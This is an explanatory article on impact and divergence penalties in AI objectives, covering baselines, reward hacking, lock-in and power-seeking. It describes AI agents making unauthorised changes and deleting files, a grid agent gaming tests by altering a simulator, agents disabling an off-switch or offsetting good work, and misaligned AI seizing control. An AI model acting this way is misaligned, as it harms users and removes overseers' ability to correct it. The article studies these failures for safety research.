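# Impact penalties and divergence penalties in the design of AI objectives

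## What an impact penalty is and the problem it addresses

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI system's reward in proportion to how much the system changes the world. Some researchers call it an impact regulariser. It is meant to steer the system towards ways of doing its task that leave other things roughly as they were, without anyone having to list those things. A divergence penalty instead reduces the reward when the system acts unlike a policy that people already trust. A time-bounded objective limits how long the system can gain reward from what happens in the world. All of these designs address the problem that people can rarely specify everything they want left alone, even though they can usually state the task they want done.

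### Rewards, policies and values

Most work on impact penalties uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. At each time step, the world is in some state, and the system, called the agent, takes an action and receives a reward. The world then moves to a new state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions, usually given as a probability for each action in each state.

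Later rewards count for less than early ones. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ times its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.90 today. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the total discounted reward that the agent will collect on average if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as

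$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The Q-value, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return for an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy $\pi$. Several impact measures use the value of a state under the best possible policy, which is the highest expected return an agent could get from that state.

The no-op is the action of doing nothing for one step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives it the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

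### The vase and the omelette

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, even if this saves only a little time. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 on arrival, the path through the vase takes 10 steps, the path around it takes 12, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The short path is worth 0.904 and the long one 0.886. Because the reward function gives the vase no value, the robot breaks it for a gain of 0.018.

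Krakovna and colleagues give a second case, in which an agent must break eggs to carry out its task of making an omelette. Broken eggs are as irreversible as a broken vase, so irreversibility alone cannot distinguish the two cases. They differ in whether the task requires the damage. A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task does not require. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could have taken slightly longer and walked round it, whereas breaking the eggs is an intended effect.

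The line between side effects and intended effects is harder to draw in larger tasks. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a system that builds a house for a homeless family. A good penalty would discourage the system from stripping the neighbours' houses for materials, but not from improving the family's circumstances once they have moved in, even though that improvement is a much larger change to the world than the house itself.

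Language-model agents doing office work now cause side effects like the broken vase. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked every change the models made against a list of changes the user had authorised. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and some agents also commented, unasked, on a linked internal ticket. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. A test of task success alone would have passed those successful runs despite the unauthorised changes.

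Much of that total comes from ambiguous requests, on which the models acted without asking 38.8% of the time, although their instructions told them to ask first. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The benchmark counts breaches of permission and does not measure harm. Some of the failures also look like misunderstanding, which an impact penalty alone would not fix. Still, the models finished tasks at similar rates but differed by a factor of 4.7 in how often they overstepped, which suggests that designers can improve restraint separately from competence.

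Agents also cause more serious damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed or exposed people's files. Overwriting accounts for 44% of them and deletion for 39%, and 42% involve harm outside the project the agent was working on. A collection of reports cannot show how often agents do this, but it does show that side effects like the broken vase happen to real files, including people's home directories.

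### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Side effects are one symptom of a more general problem, which is that the reward designers write down is nearly always a proxy reward, an approximation of what they want. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy but that the designers did not want. In the standard example, from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn its reward by shutting off its camera.

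Keeping the reward narrow and simple usually fails to prevent this, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues showed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, across the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. A constant reward is useless for training, so every useful proxy in that setting is hackable in principle. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition: hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. Divergence penalties use the same idea of comparing a trained policy with one that people find acceptable.

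An impact penalty can discourage side effects, such as the robot breaking the vase while doing its job. It would do little to prevent the camera trick, because the robot with its camera off changes almost nothing in the room, even though it has not done its job.

### The general formula

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, gave a common form that covers most proposals. In slightly simplified notation, the agent receives

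$$R(s_t) = r(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

where $r$ is the reward the designer specified and the rest is the penalty. It leaves the designer three choices:

- The baseline, $b_t$, is the state or course of events against which the formula measures the agent's effects, for instance what would have happened had the agent done nothing.
- The deviation measure, $d$, is the rule that turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number.
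- The penalty strength, $\lambda$, sets how much that number counts against the task reward.

Krakovna and colleagues write β for the penalty's strength, and other papers use μ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still builds on a reward minus $\lambda$ times a penalty, and assumes from the start that the designer's reward may be wrong. "Baseline" can mislead here, because elsewhere it often means a level of performance to beat. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the side-effects literature uses it to mean a reference point for measuring impact, without implying that the baseline is a good result.

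Suppose the formula counts each broken object as a deviation of 1 and penalizes it once, when it breaks. In the hallway, the robot gains 0.018 by going through the vase, so any $\lambda$ above about 0.02 makes it go around. In the kitchen, if an omelette takes three eggs and earns a reward of 1, the agent will still cook as long as $\lambda$ is below about 0.3. Any $\lambda$ between about 0.02 and 0.3 therefore protects the vase and still allows the omelette.

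However, the deviation measure counts the vase and the eggs alike, without distinguishing the broken vase as a side effect. The robot spares the vase only because the way round is short. If the way round took 100 extra steps, the robot would lose 0.57 by taking it and would break the vase at any strength in that range. The penalty also falls on changes that people would welcome. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) makes this objection and proposes inferring what people care about from how they have already arranged their surroundings.

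Defenders of the penalty make a related argument. Lindner and colleagues split the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about how to behave in the environment whatever the task. Designers tend to get the first part roughly right because they are thinking about the task, but they forget things in the second. Since people have already shaped most environments to suit themselves, "do not change much" is a rough substitute for what is missing. Amodei and colleagues likewise expected side effects to be negative on average, because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences. The argument is plausible for an office or a file system. It is weaker where the status quo is bad, as in a hospital ward, and the task reward must then provide all of the incentive for change.

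### Why a penalty and not a prohibition

Forbidding specific kinds of damage, such as breaking vases, works only for hazards the designer thinks of. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that there are too many kinds of "vase" to list: the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. The difficulty resembles the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified in 1969 when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. Such a description must state what an action changes and also what it leaves the same, for example that dropping an object does not alter its colour. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* notes that whoever writes the rules has to think of all these statements, most of which are too obvious to come to mind. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, there are 100,000 pairs to consider. A reward function has the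 same problem, but an omission in it permits damage, whereas an omission in a logical theory only blocks a conclusion.

A list of prohibited effects also has to grow as the system becomes more powerful. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) imagined a designer who adds "and don't kill anyone" to an AI's goal, then has to add clauses against imprisoning people and against reducing their happiness or sense of liberty as the system's possible influence widens. A general penalty on impact would spare the designer from listing each harm, and the same penalty might work for different jobs, since knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning.

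Another option is to turn the general measure of impact into a hard constraint. Krakovna and colleagues considered a rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable. Such a rule forbids making an omelette, however large the reward, because the eggs can't be put back in their shells. Hard constraints suit cases where designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, but they are too rigid as a general guard against side effects.

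The flexibility of a penalty is also a weakness, because a large enough task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. To prevent this, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed capping the task reward at a level the system could nearly reach without much difficulty, and leaving the penalty uncapped. Past some level of impact, the penalty would then outweigh any possible task reward.

### Charging for unfamiliar behaviour

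A divergence penalty keeps the shape of the formula and changes what $d$ compares. In place of two states of the world it takes two probability distributions over actions, one from the agent's policy and one from a reference policy, the trusted policy from which the penalty discourages departure. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives for distributions $P$ and $Q$ as

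$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose the reference policy turns left or right with probability 0.5 each, and the trained policy turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. The left turn contributes $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.53$ and the right turn $0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5) \approx -0.16$, so the divergence is about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence between identical policies is zero. The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping them gives about 0.51 nats.

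KL divergence becomes infinite when an event has some probability under $P$ but none under $Q$. This can be useful in a divergence penalty, since it forbids actions that the trusted policy would never take. But Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to compare the future in which someone switches an AI on with the future in which nobody does. Each future rules out something that is certain in the other, so the KL divergence between them is infinite. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore rejected it as a measure of impact on the world.

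### Two aims

Armstrong and Levinstein's paper, which is dated 2015 and appeared online in 2017, is the earliest of the three that set up the field. Both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Armstrong was also affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They wrote the agent's utility as $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ measures success at the task, $R$ measures impact, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty. They were concerned about very powerful systems with simple goals. Such a system, told to filter spam, could do so by shutting down the internet. They hoped that a low-impact system would filter a few more messages and otherwise take no disruptive action, even if its goal was dangerous as written.

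Amodei and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain and OpenAI, brought the idea to mainstream machine learning in 2016 with a different emphasis. They thought extreme scenarios led to needlessly speculative discussion, and they treated side effects as an engineering problem that researchers could start testing right away in toy environments full of obstacles. That same year, Taylor and colleagues at MIRI classed impact measures partly as work on "error tolerance", the attempt to build systems that stay safe when their objective is somewhat wrong.

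The same formula serves two aims. One is to keep ordinary systems from causing harmful side effects while they work. The other is to limit a very capable system that has the wrong goal. In its starkest form, stated in *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), the second aim is that the AI should refrain from drastic changes to the world simply because they are drastic.

The aims call for different measures and different standards of success. An office robot's penalty should cover changes to furniture and files. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested tracking a great many variables, including the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, which is irrelevant to an office and which only an extremely powerful system could change. A firm might accept an agent that oversteps in a small share of its tasks and repair the damage afterwards. Taylor and colleagues held that methods for advanced systems should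 not depend on the system failing to think of some strategy, and that even one error may be unacceptable.

Evidence that a penalty achieves the first aim is therefore only partial evidence that it achieves the second. Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in gridworlds, simulated rooms made of a few squares, and offered the results as a proof of concept. If an agent walks around a vase in such a room, this shows that the incentive works when the detour adds only a few steps. The second aim requires the incentive to work even when the agent must give up a very large gain, including the gain from lock-in, a state of affairs so stable that later people can no longer change it.

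## How an optimising system could lock in an outcome

Lock-in is the largest harm that researchers hope these penalties could limit. The owner of a broken vase can replace it, but a locked-in outcome does harm for as long as it lasts. Rulers have often tried to make their arrangements permanent but have nearly always failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, collapsed after 12 years. Anyone who worries that AI could cause lock-in therefore has to explain why the future would differ from the past.

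### How a goal could outlast its authors

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the most detailed explanation. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do all relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. The paper defines lock-in as a question about the long-run future going from open to nearly settled. This includes cases where rulers could change course but never will.

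The argument begins with storing the goal. Writing preserves only a little of what its writers thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. An AGI could hold a far more detailed version of a goal and apply it to new cases. The institution that kept the AGI could also copy it exactly and repair damaged copies. The simplest way to repair errors is to keep several copies and set each bit to the value most of them share. If each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of corruption, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five. This works only if the errors are independent. A meteor that hit a data centre would destroy every copy inside, so the institution would also spread its copies around the world.

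An exact record does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Human institutions rely on staff who have their own desires and eventually die. Finnveden and colleagues suppose instead that AGI systems aligned with the goal do all the essential work. Those systems would have to learn about a changing world, which might shift their values. To guard against this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system whenever a hard question arose. It could also give several copies the evidence in different orders and check that they agree. If it feared drift enough, it could refuse to consider certain arguments, or halt philosophy and technology altogether. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) restates the argument and compares the fresh copies to the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton returning to explain what they meant by the US Constitution.

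The institution also has to survive, and the argument assumes that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. Natural disasters that could end civilisation are rare. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun, and AI systems that ran on nuclear power could wait for it to clear. Many coups succeed because soldiers or officials change sides, which loyal AGI systems would not do. There could also be enough of these systems to watch everyone else, since hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain already rented for about $10 an hour in 2022.

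### What the argument assumes

Finnveden and colleagues regard the claims about storing goals and preventing disruption as solid. They are less sure that AGI systems would keep their values, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. That claim also requires people to solve at least an easy version of the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend. It would be the easy version because human-level systems would be enough and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods. The researchers are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, since an institution that accepted complete stagnation would meet few new situations. Over longer periods, it might meet a stronger alien civilisation.

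These claims are about what is feasible. The paper does not claim that anyone would choose to build such an institution, or that the future must depend on choices people make now, since people might reach similar values after enough reflection. It also does not claim that lock-in would need a dominant institution or much deliberate effort, since values might settle by themselves if people stopped dying and technology stopped changing.

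The paper also leaves aside whether a misaligned AI that had seized power could make its rule stable. Such a system could copy itself and correct errors just as an institution could. But it would still have to keep its values while it learned and build subordinates that shared them.

Power does not have to be permanently secure from the start to lock in an outcome. Forethought, a research group, describes a government that is safe for 10 years and uses them to become safe for another 20, then uses those to become safe for another 40. It calls this "lock-in escape velocity". No single step has to be drastic, so a penalty on drastic changes may not prevent it. Forethought also expects uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, though this figure is a judgement rather than the output of a model.

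### Why a long horizon rewards guarding an outcome

A human ruler might want permanence out of vanity or fear. An AI system would have an incentive to secure an outcome if its objective counted every future year in which the outcome held. Suppose a system earns one point for each such year, and each year the outcome has a chance $h$ of ending for good. Over a horizon of $N$ years, the expected number of points is

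$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}(1-h)^t$$

The table gives this total for a yearly risk of 1% and for half that risk.

| Horizon | Expected years at 1% | Expected years at 0.5% | Gain from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.47 | 9.73 | 0.26 |
| 100 years | 62.8 | 78.5 | 15.7 |
| 1,000 years | 99.0 | 197.7 | 98.7 |
| No limit | 99 | 199 | 100 |

Suppose the system must give up the equivalent of five years of the outcome to halve the risk. With a 10-year horizon, doing so would leave it worse off, but with a 1,000-year horizon it would come out almost 94 years ahead. With no time limit, the expected total is close to $1/h$ years, where $h$ is the annual risk, so each halving roughly doubles it. Going from 1% to 0.5% adds 100 years and going from 0.5% to 0.25% adds another 200, so further protection remains very valuable however safe the outcome already is.

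Many outcomes are most likely to end because people change their minds. The easiest way for an optimising system to halve the risk of such an outcome ending may then be to take the decision away from people.

Discounting weakens the incentive much as a short horizon does. If each year counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, halving the risk adds only 0.4 discounted years even with no end date, whereas at 0.99 it adds about 17. Some designers propose objectives with a time limit because a short horizon weakens the incentive. Finnveden and colleagues make the same point about human values, arguing that people who do not discount the future and always gain from more resources would consider it critical to spend resources on long-term stability.

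### Wrong goals and the incentive to gain power

Few designers would tell a system to preserve one outcome for ever, but the catastrophic convergence conjecture, from research on impact penalties, suggests why many other goals could be just as dangerous. It holds that the best way to pursue a wrong goal in the real world tends to be catastrophic, mainly because gaining power helps. Power here means the ability to achieve many different goals. A system that makes paper clips and one that makes staples would both do better if they had more energy and money and nobody could switch them off. As they took those resources, people would lose the ability to get most of what they want.

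Two further claims support the conjecture. The first is that people who still control the future can probably make it fairly good. The second is that a system would realistically take control from people only to advance its own goal, since few goals reward harming people for its own sake. The conjecture allows for exceptions. A reward that is highest when the agent does nothing is wrong but harmless, and an AI could start a war by mismanaging a power grid without seeking power. If the conjecture is broadly right, designers could prevent most catastrophes by penalising gains in power, even before they knew how to specify the right goal. Attainable utility preservation is an attempt to do this.

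The best-known formal support is a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified case, an agent can end up either shut down or in one of two rooms. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these three states, and four of them put the highest reward in a room. If there were 99 rooms, staying switched on would be best under 99% of the assignments. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

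Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments support such a strong conclusion. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. With 1,000 dream states and two rooms, the same counting implies that nearly all reward functions favour going to Dreamland. Either this is an easy way to make AI safe, or a sensible agent would treat all the dream states as much the same. If it would, counting states is little help in predicting whether it would resist shutdown. This is a strong objection to the counting argument, because the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states.

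Thorstad also distinguishes between what would help an agent and what it would do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI systems would disempower humanity, one has to show that they would care too little about the consequences to hold back. Thorstad doubts this, partly because language models understand moral limits. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

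That test is weak evidence, since a model can know a rule and still break it, as some of the office agents in *Task Success Is Not Enough* did. The conjecture is also incomplete, because it describes the best possible policy for a goal, and training on a reward does not necessarily produce a system that pursues that reward as a goal. The danger is clearest for a system that plans far ahead, pursues one objective very well and has no competing concerns. How closely real systems will resemble this is an empirical question.

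### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) raise a similar concern without assuming anything about power. They study consequentialist objectives, which score an agent only on the outcome. The designer writes a proxy reward once, in advance. A very capable agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

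Their definition of catastrophe uses two reference values, both measured in true reward, which is what the designer wants:

- The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, and the world goes on as before.
- The primordial value, $\bar V$, is the best expected result of expertly maximising an objective that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

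Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two. In this model an agent that acts at random is useless but safe, so harm comes from competence. The paper gives the example of a coding agent that runs an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. This raises the risk of a huge blackout. As with the vases, there are too many such tricks to forbid in advance.

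The main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy reward $\hat r$ must carry about the true reward $r^*$ if the agent is to stay above the threshold on average:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\mathrm{att}}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when an agent maximises the unrelated objective. $p_{\mathrm{att}}$ is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. It is tiny because an outcome in this model is an entire future history. The designer therefore has to specify which of a vast number of outcomes are acceptable, in case the preferred ones are unattainable.

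The size of the bound depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$, and a $p_{\mathrm{att}}$ of one in a billion, the divergence is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or only 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes because they suppose that specifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes.

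The theorem also assumes that the designer's wishes have no bearing on which outcomes are attainable, and that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But people do generalise, and someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and the paper argues that the requirement would usually remain enormous. That depends on how large the groups are and how easily the agent can reach them. The theorems establish that a fixed objective can be hopelessly hard to specify, but they don't establish whether real objectives are.

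The paper's positive result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies to maximise

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\hat r]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

where $P_0$ is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. This is a divergence penalty, except that $\lambda$ multiplies the reward, so a smaller $\lambda$ means a stronger penalty. Provided that some of the uninformed policies can turn out better than others, then however few bits the designer can supply, there is a proxy reward and a value of $\lambda$ with which the agent does better on average than $V_0$. Limiting its capability by the right amount therefore avoids catastrophe and still produces something useful. The theorem gives no method for finding either the proxy reward or the right $\lambda$, and an average above $V_0$ does not exclude an occasional disaster. Marklund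 and colleagues also suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works, so that the objective is no longer fixed in advance.

### The case for restraint

Even a well-aligned system could lock in an outcome. It would do what its operators want, but that does not settle whose wishes should shape the future. If the operators' goal always benefits from more resources and more time, their system has the same incentive to dominate as a misaligned one. Two people whose values agree in ordinary life may want very different futures once a powerful system pursues one set of values to the limit. The operators might be a handful of engineers and executives. Even a worldwide vote would entrench one generation's values, and few people today wish the ancient Greeks had entrenched theirs.

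Supporters of restraint therefore want AI systems with limited goals, such as finding a cure for a disease, rather than open-ended ones, such as making as much profit as possible. An impact penalty is one possible way to impose these limits. But the two kinds of goal are hard to separate, because one system could write a detailed plan for maximising profit and another could carry it out, and each would have a limited task.

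A system with a strong impact penalty might also let someone else's unrestrained system lock in an outcome, because stopping a takeover would itself be a large impact. Supporters reply that many restrained systems could together hold off a newcomer if they also opposed domination, and that aligned systems face the same threat from misaligned ones. This defence would probably need more restrained systems than aligned ones, since each would do less. Forethought adds that declining to lock in one's own values can look reckless to people who fear that a fascist regime will later lock in its own.

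Some stability is also desirable. Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights as something people might want to secure for a very long time, and point out that preventing anyone from ever locking in bad values may itself require a lasting institution. They suggest one that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection.

Restraint in one AI system would have to carry over to later ones, because AI systems help to build their successors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI will not help it trample on other states. A system could refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same guarantee. But the technology that made this rule permanent could also lock in malicious principles, and it would suppress people's ability to change an AI system's goals, an ability that many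 researchers consider essential for preventing accidents.

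## Choosing the baseline

An impact penalty deters an agent only from changes that are counted as its own effects, and which changes count depends on the baseline. A bad baseline can miss some harms or, worse, give the agent a reason to cause harm that the task reward alone would not have given it.

### Three candidates

Write $T_\varnothing(s)$ for the state that follows $s$ when the agent does nothing for one step, and $T_\varnothing^t(s)$ for the state after $t$ such steps. Most research compares three baselines:

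- The starting state, $b_t = s_0$, is the world as it stood when the agent began work.
- Inaction since the start, $b_t = T_\varnothing^t(s_0)$, is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted.
- Stepwise inaction, $b_t = T_\varnothing(s_{t-1})$, is the world as it would now be if the agent had done everything it did except its last action.

Suppose a robot starts work in a kitchen at noon, moves a chair at 12:05 and takes another action just before 12:10. At 12:10, a penalty with a starting-state baseline compares the kitchen with one where the clock reads noon and the chair is in its old place. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the clock in the comparison kitchen reads 12:10, but the chair is still in its old place. If the baseline is stepwise inaction, the clock reads 12:10 and the chair is where the robot put it.

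In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) set out what a designer assumes by choosing each baseline. The starting state makes sense if people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. Inaction since the start makes sense if the processes already under way then, such as people going about their work, would keep the world in good order. Stepwise inaction makes sense if those processes keep readjusting to what the agent does. If the agent moves a chair and a cook starts using it in its new place, that place becomes part of the normal state of the kitchen.

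The baselines also require different amounts of knowledge. For the starting-state baseline, an agent only has to remember how things were when it began. For stepwise inaction, it has to predict what would happen over the next step if it did nothing. For inaction since the start, it has to simulate what would have happened if it had never acted, and the period it has to simulate grows as it keeps working.

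### Interfering with change the agent did not cause

The starting state is the easiest baseline to use, but a penalty measured from it also counts changes the agent did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. The customer will eat the sushi whether or not anyone switches the agent on. Once the sushi is eaten, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

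This is interference, and Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave it a formal definition. Take away the task reward, so that the agent cares only about the term meant to prevent side effects. Let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under that term alone, and let $\pi'$ be the default policy, such as doing nothing. There is an incentive to interfere if some policy $\pi$ has

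$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

An agent with no task should have nothing to gain by acting. In the restaurant, however, the agent gains by grabbing the dish, because it avoids the penalty it would get if it stayed idle and the sushi was eaten.

If the baseline for an impact penalty is the state of the world on the day the system started, the penalty also counts changes that people make. A powerful system would then have a reason to stop people from changing the world.

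### Undoing good work

Using inaction since the start as the baseline removes this problem, because the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too. It causes a different problem when the agent's task is to prevent something that would otherwise happen. In a second version of the conveyor belt example, a vase will fall off the end of the belt and break unless the agent takes it off, which earns a reward. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent can reduce this deviation by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

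Changing the strength of the penalty may not help. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, rescuing the vase gives a reward of 50, and the agent loses $\lambda$ for each step on which the vase is not as it would otherwise have been. If the agent keeps the vase safe, it is penalized on about 18 steps and ends with $50 - 18\lambda$. If it rescues the vase and then puts it back to break, it is penalized on perhaps 6 steps and ends with $50 - 6\lambda$. If it does nothing, it ends with 0. The agent therefore does best by rescuing the vase and then letting it break when $\lambda$ is below about 8.3, and by leaving the vase alone when $\lambda$ is higher, so no positive $\lambda$ makes keeping the vase safe the best choice.

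Turner and colleagues introduced stepwise inaction to prevent this. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays off if the agent does nothing, so the agent receives one penalty for the rescue and none afterwards. The penalty for inaction is also always zero under this baseline.

### Harm that arrives later

The simplest form of stepwise inaction can fail to penalize delayed effects, because the baseline at each step includes whatever the agent has already set in motion. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still falling one step later and nothing has broken. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on the last step, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

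The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what would follow if the agent did nothing from now on. The designer runs one rollout from the current state $s_t$ and another from the baseline state $b_t$, then compares the states they reach after $k$ steps, $T_\varnothing^k(s_t)$ and $T_\varnothing^k(b_t)$. In the first rollout the vase falls and breaks, and in the second the agent is still holding it, so the penalty applies as soon as the agent lets go.

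An example from Turner and colleagues shows how much the rollout can change the penalty. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the penalty measures changes in the agent's ability to earn a reward of 1 for each step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, the agent can earn a total discounted reward of 250 if it disables the switch at once. If it waits one step, it can still earn 249 by disabling the switch on the next step, so the single-step comparison gives a penalty of 1. If the rollouts run past the deadline, the agent is still on only in the rollout where it disabled the switch, and the difference is 250.

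Rollouts require a model good enough to predict delayed harm, and they assume that the agent stops acting after its present action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout it can't prepare for its landing, so it is penalized for a fall that it would have avoided. They suggest rolling forward with the agent's current policy instead.

### The gridworld experiments

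DeepMind researchers tested how the choice of baseline affects an agent's behavior in 2018 and 2019, using small grid environments. In one environment, a conveyor belt moved an object one square after each action, and the agent could push the object off. Krakovna and colleagues first compared two baselines: the starting state and the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. The agent earned 50 points for saving a vase from the belt, but in a version with a sushi dish it had no task and earned no reward. Every agent with the starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt. No agent with the inaction baseline learned to do so, although one sometimes knocked the dish off by accident.

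In the vase version, the result also depended on how the penalty measured deviation. One measure added up differences in the positions of the agent and the object. With the inaction baseline, this measure led to offsetting when the penalty was below a certain strength. When the penalty was stronger, the agent never touched the vase, as in the earlier arithmetic. The simplest form of relative reachability, which counts states that have become harder to reach, avoided the problem. An agent holding a rescued vase can still break it at any time, so it has lost no options and incurs no penalty.

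In the 2019 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues added stepwise inaction and tried more combinations. They used a tabular Q-learning agent, which keeps an estimated value for every action in every state. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, repeated the runs with 20 random seeds, and searched over a grid of penalty strengths. They also gave the sushi agent a reward for reaching a goal, because learning had been unstable without one.

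Turner and colleagues ran a separate comparison with a different measure, attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. Their agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. One grid reused the vase on the belt. In another, a pallet was moving towards a person, and the agent was supposed to leave the pallet alone.

| Baseline | Sushi, Krakovna and colleagues | Vase, Krakovna and colleagues | Pallet, Turner and colleagues | Vase, Turner and colleagues |
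|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi | Keeps vase safe | Stops the pallet | Keeps vase safe |
| Inaction since the start | Leaves it alone | Puts vase back | Leaves it alone | Puts vase back |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves it alone | Keeps vase safe | Leaves it alone | Keeps vase safe |

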